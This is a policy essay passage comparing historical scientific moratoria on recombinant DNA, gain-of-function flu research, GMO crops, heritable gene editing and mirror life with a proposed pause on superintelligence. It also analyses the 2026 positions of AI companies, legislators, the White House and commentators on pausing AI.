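In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA. They usually copied it inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and some worried that a dangerous new strain would escape. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the second would add DNA from animal viruses, including some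 that cause cancer. The eleven signers set no end date. They wanted the pause to last until researchers had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading, and they proposed an international meeting for early 1975.

The meeting took place that February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Until then, every laboratory kept to the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The participants agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, but to keep a few experiments on hold, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 1976) replaced the participants' recommendations with stricter guidelines, which were announced and took effect on 23 June 1976. Some accounts, such as Grady's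 (2012) *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, therefore date the end of the pause to 1976.

Scientists learned little about how dangerous recombinant DNA experiments were during the seven-month moratorium before Asilomar. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) admit that nobody knew whether bacteria carrying DNA from higher organisms could infect people or animals. But participants had realised that they could contain the experiments better by building strains of bacteria that would barely survive outside a laboratory. The later guidelines required some experiments to use strains of which only about one cell in 100 million would survive outside. Evidence about the danger came mostly after the work resumed. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) counts hundreds of millions of experiments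 over thirty years without a documented hazard to public health.

An AI pause on this model would end when developers could contain a system, even if they didn't yet know whether it was safe. Relying on containment was reasonable for bacteria, which cannot look for weaknesses in the laboratory, but a superintelligence might look for them. Biologists could also restart gradually, beginning with the safest experiments, whereas the standard example treats the launch of a superintelligence as a single, irreversible event.

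### Two pauses on dangerous germs

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely spreads between people but often kills those who catch it. In 2011, two teams made versions that could spread between ferrets, and the US government asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to leave out details that would let others repeat the work. On 20 January 2012, the teams and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). Only 39 people signed the letter announcing the pause, *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012).

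Researchers paused their work on the transmission of H5N1 avian influenza so that they would have time to explain its benefits and the precautions they took. Governments then wanted time to review the precautions, and the pause lasted until January 2013, about six times as long as planned. By October 2012, three of its leaders wanted to end it. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that scientists with their own government's approval should go back to work. By then, the extra months had produced conflicting decisions about containment. Dutch advisers had judged an enhanced version of the second-highest level adequate, while Canada's public health agency required the highest.

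The second pause covered a wider group of experiments, known as gain-of-function research, that make germs more contagious or more deadly. On 17 October 2014, the US government stopped new federal funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS. Federal laboratories had recently mishandled anthrax and bird flu (Steenhuysen, 2017, *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs*). The pause had no set end date. The government would lift it after adopting a new policy, and did so on 19 December 2017 (NIH, 2017, *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*). Under that policy, independent experts had to review the riskiest proposals before the government funded them.

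Officials can meet a condition of this kind just by publishing a policy, even if the policy doesn't settle the dispute. Some of the experts quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* thought the guidance left important questions open, such as how to publish dangerous findings responsibly. In May 2025, the president ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research again until another policy was ready. An AI pause that ended when governments adopted "adequate rules" could also end before the dispute was settled, and later be reimposed.

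### New Zealand's pause ended on time, but few releases followed

New Zealand's two-year limit was the second stage of a longer pause. In May 2000, the government set up a Royal Commission on genetic modification, and the main scientific and commercial organisations agreed not to apply for releases during its inquiry. They later extended that promise to 31 October 2001, according to the Ministry for the Environment's *Royal Commission on Genetic Modification*. New Zealand went almost three and a half years without new applications for most releases, from the first promise to the end of the legal limit.

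The government wanted to use the second stage to amend the law, fund research on the effects of modified organisms, study the economics of growing modified crops and set up a Bioethics Council, according to Scoop's *Royal Commission on Genetic Modification* (2001), which reproduces its decisions. It exempted releases that directly benefited human or animal health. It also let field trials resume under stricter rules, so researchers could keep learning during the pause. New Zealand's Parliament did not pass the necessary law, the *Hazardous Substances and New Organisms (Genetically Modified Organisms) Amendment Act 2002* (2002), until May 2002, but it backdated the limit to 29 October 2001 and set it to expire at the end of 29 October 2003.

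New Zealand's moratorium on genetically modified organisms expired as planned in 2003. In Scoop's *New GM legislation in force as moratorium expires* (2003), the environment minister, Marian Hobbs, said that the government had strengthened the law and no longer needed the moratorium. She also promised that "the floodgates will not suddenly open". She was right, according to figures in the *Gene technology media pack* from the business ministry, MBIE. New Zealand has approved only three unconditional releases since the original law on new organisms came into force, all for medical uses. The strict approval process is probably part of the reason, though farmers may also have had little interest in modified crops.

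The pause ended when the law said it would, but almost none of the activity it had blocked followed. This should worry people who count on a launch after ten years. If a ten-year AI pause gave way to a licensing system that never issued a licence, people alive today would be about as badly off as under a permanent ban, even though nobody would have broken the agreement.

### How Switzerland's five years became 25

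The Swiss ban also began with an end date and a plan for research. Voters approved it in November 2005, and it was due to expire on 27 November 2010. It has never covered field trials or imported food, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*. Soon after the ban began, the government launched a national research programme on the benefits and risks of modified plants. Its results were not due until 2012, so ministers asked for three more years so that researchers could finish "without political pressure", in the words of the Swiss Federal Council's *Extension of moratorium “For GMO-free agriculture”*.

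The programme reported in 2012 that it had found no harm to health or the environment from the plants themselves, but Parliament kept the ban. By 2015, the government wanted it to run until 2021 so that officials could work out how to protect farmers who did not grow modified crops and preserve choice for shoppers, according to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements*. The next extension ran to the end of 2025. The lower house backed it by 144 votes to 27 and refused to exempt newer gene-editing methods, according to AgroPages' *National Council must report on coexistence and liability*.

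In 2025, the ban was extended because a replacement law was not ready. According to Swissinfo, the government feared a legal gap if the ban lapsed first. The original proposal was for two more years, but ministers asked for and got five. Swissinfo reports that nobody in the upper house voted against the extension. The lower house had approved it by 153 votes to 42 in March, as Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* (2025) reports.

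Each extension had a sensible reason, and most of the reasons were new. The moratorium grew from five years to 25 over several votes, so opponents never had one decision to fight. The ban was also popular. VLOG's *Switzerland extends moratorium also for new genetic engineering* describes a survey in which 79% of people supported the extension that began in 2021. Syngenta and Bayer, which sell modified seed and presumably would have preferred less support for the ban, fund the platform that ran the survey.

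### Calls for a pause that nobody jointly adopted

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos, a change they could pass on to their own children. A Chinese court later jailed him for three years. In March 2019, leading scientists called for a moratorium of about five years on creating children with heritable edits. They wanted each nation to "voluntarily commit" to approving no clinical use of such editing until certain conditions were met, according to BioSpace's *Alliance for Regenerative Medicine Issues Guiding Ethical Principles for Gene Editing*.

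Governments did not set up the international framework the scientists wanted, and the proposed five-year moratorium would have ended in 2024. Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) announced the next call, for a ten-year moratorium, on behalf of three organisations. In their joint statement, ISCT (2025) and its partners cited the lack of safety evidence, the small number of patients who would need the technique as other treatments improved, and the absence of ethical agreement.

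The statement calling for a moratorium on heritable genome editing has no legal force, according to BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*. National laws are the main restraint, and the United States, European countries and many others already ban the practice, according to Flinn (2025), *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing*. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) reports that the organisations repeated their call in November 2025, after news reports of companies that wanted to make heritable editing normal. He Jiankui is out of prison and editing genes again, without government support, according to Foong (2025), *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*.

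Many of life's molecules, including DNA, have a mirror-image form, as a left hand mirrors a right, and a mirror organism would be made with those reversed forms. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) recounts that in December 2024 an international group of scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Some of the scientists had worked towards mirror life and then stopped. They believe that nobody is now trying to make it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

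There is still no formal ban on mirror life. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends voluntary commitments from scientists and funders first, then government rules. The delay could matter. According to BBC Science Focus, the UN's scientific advisers concluded in March 2026 that the ability to build mirror life was growing and could spread to more people as costs fell. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports that researchers may at least have found a way to detect it.

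Someone who counts only the living and someone who counts future generations can both support a permanent ban on making mirror bacteria, so the two views have almost nothing to bargain over. Present people would lose very little from this ban, because scientists could go on studying mirror molecules for medicine. The World Health Organization also recommends against making mirror bacteria while allowing research on mirror molecules, according to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026).

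### Why some pauses end and others continue

A small expert community makes a pause easier to start and keep, but does not ensure that it ends on time. The 39 flu researchers could agree in weeks, yet they spent most of a year waiting for governments. The recombinant DNA pause was also easier to keep because NIH funded most of the American work and could withhold the money. One person outside such a group can be enough to defeat the purpose of a pause, as He Jiankui showed.

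Giving a moratorium a clear research question helps only if the answer would change people's minds. In 1975, scientists wanted a safe way to do recombinant DNA experiments, so better containment was enough. The Swiss government commissioned research on the risks of genetically modified crops, but many supporters of the ban also cared about how their food was grown and what farmers could sell as natural, which studies of soil or insects could not settle. A conditional pause on AI would have the same weakness if many of its supporters would oppose superintelligence even if the safety tests went well.

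How long a moratorium lasts also depends on how much people lose by waiting. Swiss shoppers can buy ordinary food, and Swiss farmers can sell theirs as free of modified crops, so hardly anyone notices what they lose from the ban. The flu researchers had no substitute for their experiments and soon pressed to resume them. A pause can therefore last for decades without strong support if people lose little from it, but larger losses give some group a reason to end it.

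Organised opposition explains less than one might expect about whether a moratorium ends. New Zealand had plenty of it. According to the NZ Herald, genetic technology was one of the defining political issues of 2002 and caused a bitter row between Labour and the Greens. The moratorium still ended, because the government wanted to keep its options open and had finished the legal changes it had promised. Switzerland's moratorium also had an expiry date, but parliament kept postponing it. An expiry date seems to work when the people in power want the pause to end, so it offers less protection against an indefinite pause than it appears to.

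A longer moratorium also gives opposition more time to grow. Berg thinks Asilomar succeeded partly because scientists settled the matter before an "entrenched, intransigent and chronic opposition" could form. The seven-month moratorium left little time for that. A ten-year pause would give opponents of AI time to set up organisations, win elections and get used to the world without it.

If a ten-year pause overran in the same proportion as the Swiss moratorium, it would last 50 years. In the standard example, each living person's expected life would drop from 1,023 years to about 430, while humanity's chance of success would rise from 92% to 95%. If the alternative were a coin toss between the two sides' ideal dates, living people should reject the ten-year deal if they thought such an overrun more than about 20% likely. Longtermists would be better off with the overrun than with the agreed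 ten years, so living people could not rely on them to prevent it.

### How far does the comparison carry over to AI?

The most obvious difference between the 1974 moratorium and a pause in AI development is money. The scientists who stopped work in 1974 mostly lived on public grants and had no products to sell. Commercial hopes already existed, and *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how one early experiment encouraged entrepreneurs as well as alarming biologists. But the number of products began to rise steadily only in the mid-1980s. AI companies already have customers, investors and enormous computing bills, so a pause would threaten their business. Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work for later disputes, partly because economic self-interest had become so common in them.

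The 1974 pause also won public trust because the people who called for it were giving up their own experiments. Such a sacrifice may be hard to repeat. According to Distillations, when Berg was asked on television in March 1977 whether he would do it again, he said he didn't know.

Rivalry between states further weakens the comparison. Switzerland and New Zealand could act alone because a country can keep modified crops out of its own fields whatever its neighbours grow. It can't protect its citizens in the same way from a superintelligence that someone else launches. Governments disagreed about flu research in 2012, but none expected that finishing a ferret experiment first would let a country dominate the others.

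Delaying AI may also lead to far more deaths than pausing biotechnology research. Biologists did recognise that their pauses could do harm. In the 1974 letter they accepted that the pause would postpone worthwhile experiments, and Fouchier and colleagues called their flu work essential for preparing for a pandemic. But these losses were small or uncertain compared with the centuries of life that, on Bostrom's figures, each person would have after a successful launch. If people came to believe those figures, an AI pause would be much harder to extend out of habit than the Swiss ban, and much more likely to collapse early. At present most people don't seem to believe anything like that, which makes it more plausible that an AI pause would be extended out of habit, as the Swiss ban was.

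In one respect, an AI pause would be easier to enforce than a moratorium on embryo editing. A biologist can edit embryos in an ordinary laboratory, and the world learned about He Jiankui's gene-edited twins only after their birth. Training the most capable AI takes large computing sites, which are few, use a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide. Inspectors would still have to find out what the computers were doing, and better algorithms could make training easier to hide by reducing the computing power it needs.

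Visible sites would mainly help against cheating, however, and cheating neither ended nor prolonged any of the pauses in the table. They ran over because governments took longer than planned or voted to extend them. Inspections could therefore reassure longtermists that nobody will launch in year three, but they would not reassure an 80-year-old who fears that parliament will renew the pause in year ten.

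## Does a bargain between moral views carry over to real political factions?

A minister weighing two moral views decides how much each should count, but nobody decides this for the senators, companies and governments arguing over the pace of AI. Bargaining theory still explains some of what they do, but the factions of late 2026 don't correspond to the two views. They mostly disagree about how dangerous AI is, how quickly safety work can help and which country should lead, and few of them argue about whether future people count.

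### From a divided mind to a divided society

When the bargain was within one person divided between the two views, raising her confidence in the person-affecting view from 50% to 90% shortened the delay from 10.6 years to 4.4. In politics, each side's weight depends on its power instead of on confidence in its view, so a faction that owned the data centres could win a shorter delay without better moral arguments.

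Real negotiators also misstate what they want. Exaggerating their demands can help them, but they sometimes understate them too. A campaigner who wants all frontier development to stop may ask only for licensing because it sounds achievable. Opponents may then treat licensing as the extreme position and bargain down from there.

The Nash solution gives every party a veto, since no party accepts less than it would get without a deal. But a legislature needs only a majority, so two factions can agree at the expense of a third. For example, AI companies and defence officials could agree on fast development with strict export controls, leaving everyone else exposed to the risk.

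Deals between governments also need enforcement. No court can compel the United States or China to keep a promise about AI, so each would need a penalty it could impose on its own. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes limits on trade.

Future people can't vote, strike or pay a lobbyist, so the longtermist view has only as much influence as the living people who care about it. Living people are not well represented either. The person-affecting view counts all eight billion of them, but about four in five live outside the United States and China, the countries whose decisions matter most. An 80-year-old in Lagos has as much to gain from an early launch as one in Chicago, but has no US senator to contact.

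Many people with influence want things that fall outside both moral views, such as profit, national power or a secure job. Neither model gives a launch date that would suit a truck driver who fears losing his work, because a safe superintelligence in ten years could replace him as easily as a dangerous one today. He might support a pause, but good safety results would give him no reason to end it. Negotiators would have to offer him something else, such as a guaranteed income.

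### What the companies and their critics would accept

Amodei proposed three steps in September 2026. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on pace, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Some forms of the second are legally difficult without government support. He thinks even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He wants AI soon partly because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, which is a person-affecting reason for speed. But he also rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is an argument about national power.

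That is plausible if safety progress comes in an early burst, but at the steady rate assumed in the standard example, two years of progress lower the risk only from 20% to 16%.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2040*, expects slower progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China seems determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. This is a substantial concession, because he would accept a launch he considers dangerous rather than a Chinese victory.

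Amodei and Lifland could disagree just as much if both cared only about people alive today. Their dispute resembles the one between the optimist and the pessimist over test results, and better evidence could narrow it. Meeting halfway would make sense as a hedge against either of them being wrong, but it would not be a compromise between moral views.

### What campaigners for a ban want

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put the most restrictive terms into a bill in September 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules and procedures for reviewing models. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

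Much of the public case for the bill concerns people alive now. Sanders warned of a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic, and of dangers to democracy and the financial system, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some supporters expect worse. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the current path. Someone who shares that view could want a long delay without being a longtermist.

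Scholz called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which leaves room to lift it one day, whereas the bill's prohibition is permanent unless a later Congress repeals it. Other campaigners want less than the bill proposes. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi.

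### The White House and national security

President Trump has not offered to slow AI development. Roll Call reports that he told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If he is right, a delay is worth accepting only if it holds back China at least as much as the United States. This condition does not depend on the death rate or the number of future people, so neither moral view's ideal date would satisfy it.

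National-security officials' rules are a clearer guide to their terms than any offer. They are willing to slow Chinese companies for years and to hold back an American model for weeks. There are some signs that a deal is possible. Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wants the two countries to agree on basic inspections and safety standards.

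### An optimist's offer of one to two years

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a notable offer from the side of the technology optimists. In *d/acc* (2025), he favors speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves, as a middle path between unchecked acceleration and authoritarian control. He prefers to regulate AI through legal liability for those who develop, deploy or use it. If he became convinced that something "more muscular" was necessary, he would support a global "soft pause" button on industrial-scale hardware, according to Bitcoinist. Coinlive reports that the pause would cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one to two years to give humanity time to prepare.

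In the standard example, a two-year pause would raise humanity's chance of success from 80% to nearly 84%, while each living person would lose only about two of the 1,120 years they could expect with an immediate launch. If the death rate were 1% a year, living people would instead gain about 32 years from the same pause. The optimists would therefore give up little by offering it, and longtermists should want it.

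The pause might also slow safety research, which needs computing power too. If a two-year pause halved the rate of safety progress, each living person would lose about 27 expected years, and humanity's chance of success would rise by less than two percentage points. An exemption for safety work would avoid some of this loss, but inspectors would have to tell safety experiments from ordinary training.

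One critic told Buterin that the idea was naive without military enforcement, which "clearly won't happen". Buterin agreed that it would be daunting but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with very powerful AI is difficult. His offer depends on evidence that liability is not enough, and he speaks only for himself, so other optimists have not promised anything.

### Those who expect slow social change

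Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but people and organisations to adapt much more slowly. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself, citing resistance to self-driving cars. They would rather make society more resilient and reform institutions, for instance by making drug testing faster.

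On their view, a superintelligence's cures would have to wait for clinical trials, but in the model a fixed lag hardly weakens the case for haste. If the cures always arrived ten years after launch, the best delay in the standard example would rise only from 8 months to 9, because each year of waiting would still push the cures back by a year.

The result changes if people can use the pause to remove the obstacles. Suppose hospitals and regulators spent the decade preparing, so that the cures would arrive in year ten whether the launch came today or in year ten. Launching today would then give each living person about 880 expected years, and launching in year ten would give 1,023. Reforming drug trials could therefore be one of the most useful things longtermists offer in a bargain. Few reforms would work that well, but even partial success would reduce what living people lose by waiting.

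### Where the stated terms overlap

The table compares these positions on three measures.

| Faction | Outside checks on companies | Limits on AI that improves AI | A US halt before China agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, and has begun them | A speed limit | No |
| AI Futures Project | Yes | A pause in AI research | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar | Federal approval before deployment | A ban on systems that can modify their own functions | Yes |
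| White House | Voluntary audits | None offered | No |
| Buterin | Legal liability first | None specified | Offers only a global slowdown |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Yes | No unmonitored self-improvement | Not proposed |

People who disagree about much else support limits on AI that improves AI. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". In Kapoor (2025), *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, forecasters who expected superintelligence soon and sceptics who did not share recommendations that include preventing unmonitored self-improvement.

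They can agree partly because they expect the limit to have different effects. Amodei thinks AI has been speeding up its own development since summer 2026, so a limit would slow his company now. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents, which suggests to them that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. People who share that view give up little by agreeing to a limit. The agreement would be harder to maintain once developers had to decide how strict the limit should be, since Anthropic's current version is a 14-day wait and the bill threatens prison.

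### Are current policies compromises?

Several policies affect the pace of AI development, or would if adopted, but none is clearly a compromise in which each side gives something up to accommodate the other.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is an opening demand and is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The nearest thing to a concession is Casar's statement that he hopes for "medical breakthroughs" from AI and that the bill would not pause all systems. But the bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That could cover the general systems most likely to find new cures. The magazine Reason argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise today's AI.

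A bill that never passes could still change a bargain, because living people should accept a longer delay if they see even a small chance of a permanent ban. Companies may respond differently to such a threat, since their owners could lose revenue as well as years of life.

**A narrower ban on self-improving AI** could become a compromise. Casar calls it a priority for the next Congress, according to the same Reason article. Campaigners would give up a general ban, at least for now, and companies would give up their fastest route to more capable models. Existing medical systems could continue. So far it is one legislator's priority, and the two sides have not negotiated its terms.

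The June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) mentions the removal of one of them, Fable 5, as part of the background to Amodei's call for slower development. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concludes that the result is licensing in practice.

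The withdrawal lasted 19 days and applied to the use of finished models. In the standard example, a 19-day delay lowers the risk at launch by about a tenth of a percentage point. The precedent probably matters more than the delay, because a company that once assumed it could launch unless persuaded to wait now knows the government can stop it within days. That weakens the company's position in any bargain. But The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework, so neither advocates for living people nor longtermists can tell what standard a model has to meet.

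**Chip controls** are meant to slow AI development in China, and any effect on the global launch date is a by-product. Since 19 November 2026, American rules have required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains. The Business Times reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses such access entirely. The controls would improve safety mainly if American companies used their longer lead to take precautions, but they could also use it to stay further ahead.

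Voluntary agreements require less of everyone. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six AI companies signed an accord at the White House in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord has no legal force, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering binding rules. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Both documents are what Gutmann and Thompson call common ground, because nobody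 had to accept a launch date they disliked.

### How a pause can backfire

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying AI's benefits. The table sorts them by how far the pause gets.

| What happens | How it could do harm |
|---|---|
| The campaign wins no real pause | Poorly designed rules add paperwork without safety. No disaster follows ignored warnings, so people stop listening. Governments notice AI's strategic value and race harder. Some campaigners turn to violence and the issue polarises. AI companies unite against safety researchers. |
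| Development continues despite the pause | Work moves underground or to less careful countries. A national-security exemption moves it into the military. Countries cheat on a treaty or accuse each other of cheating. Hardware and algorithms improve anyway, so AI advances explosively afterwards. |
| The pause holds | It comes too early, and people refuse a later one. It causes a recession, and a gloomier public fights over what is left. The world stays exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could reduce. Enforcement leads towards totalitarian rule. The pause becomes permanent. |

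Campaigners could reply that most of these (nine of the 14, on this sorting) are failed pauses, and so count little against a pause that works. This is a good defence of the policy, since better design can prevent some of the failures, for example by leaving a military exemption out of a treaty. It is a weaker defence of campaigning, because campaigners can't be sure in advance that the pause they get will work. Bostrom accepts that even an unsuccessful campaign might help, by attracting money for safety research or making governments prepare.

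The reply is weaker against the other five harms, because stopping the failures can make those harms worse. Inspectors with more power can find more secret projects, but giving them that power also brings the world closer to the control apparatus Bostrom fears.

All three forms of pause he compares involve this trade-off. In the first, the leading developer uses up its lead taking extra precautions. The pause can outlast the lead if the competitor that catches up also agrees to stop. This form suits companies that dislike regulation, but a lead of a few months adds much safety only if progress comes in an early burst.

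The second form, a government moratorium, can last longer but brings more bureaucracy and a greater danger of military control. Bostrom thinks officials who adopt a moratorium for technical reasons are more likely to end it on time than politicians who come to power through a movement against AI. The Sanders and Casar bill has elements of both approaches, since it would give technical experts a role in the new agency while prohibiting superintelligence outright.

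The third is an international prohibition. With strict verification, it could prevent the move into military work that a national pause might cause, but it would also carry the greatest risk of becoming permanent. If verification were weak, the least cooperative states would continue in secret. The short suspension of large training runs that Bostrom suggests for the United States and China might reduce some of these risks. The suspension would suit Khanna, who wants inspections, and would start the slowdown Lifland wants. Trump would have to accept that neither country gets ahead during it.
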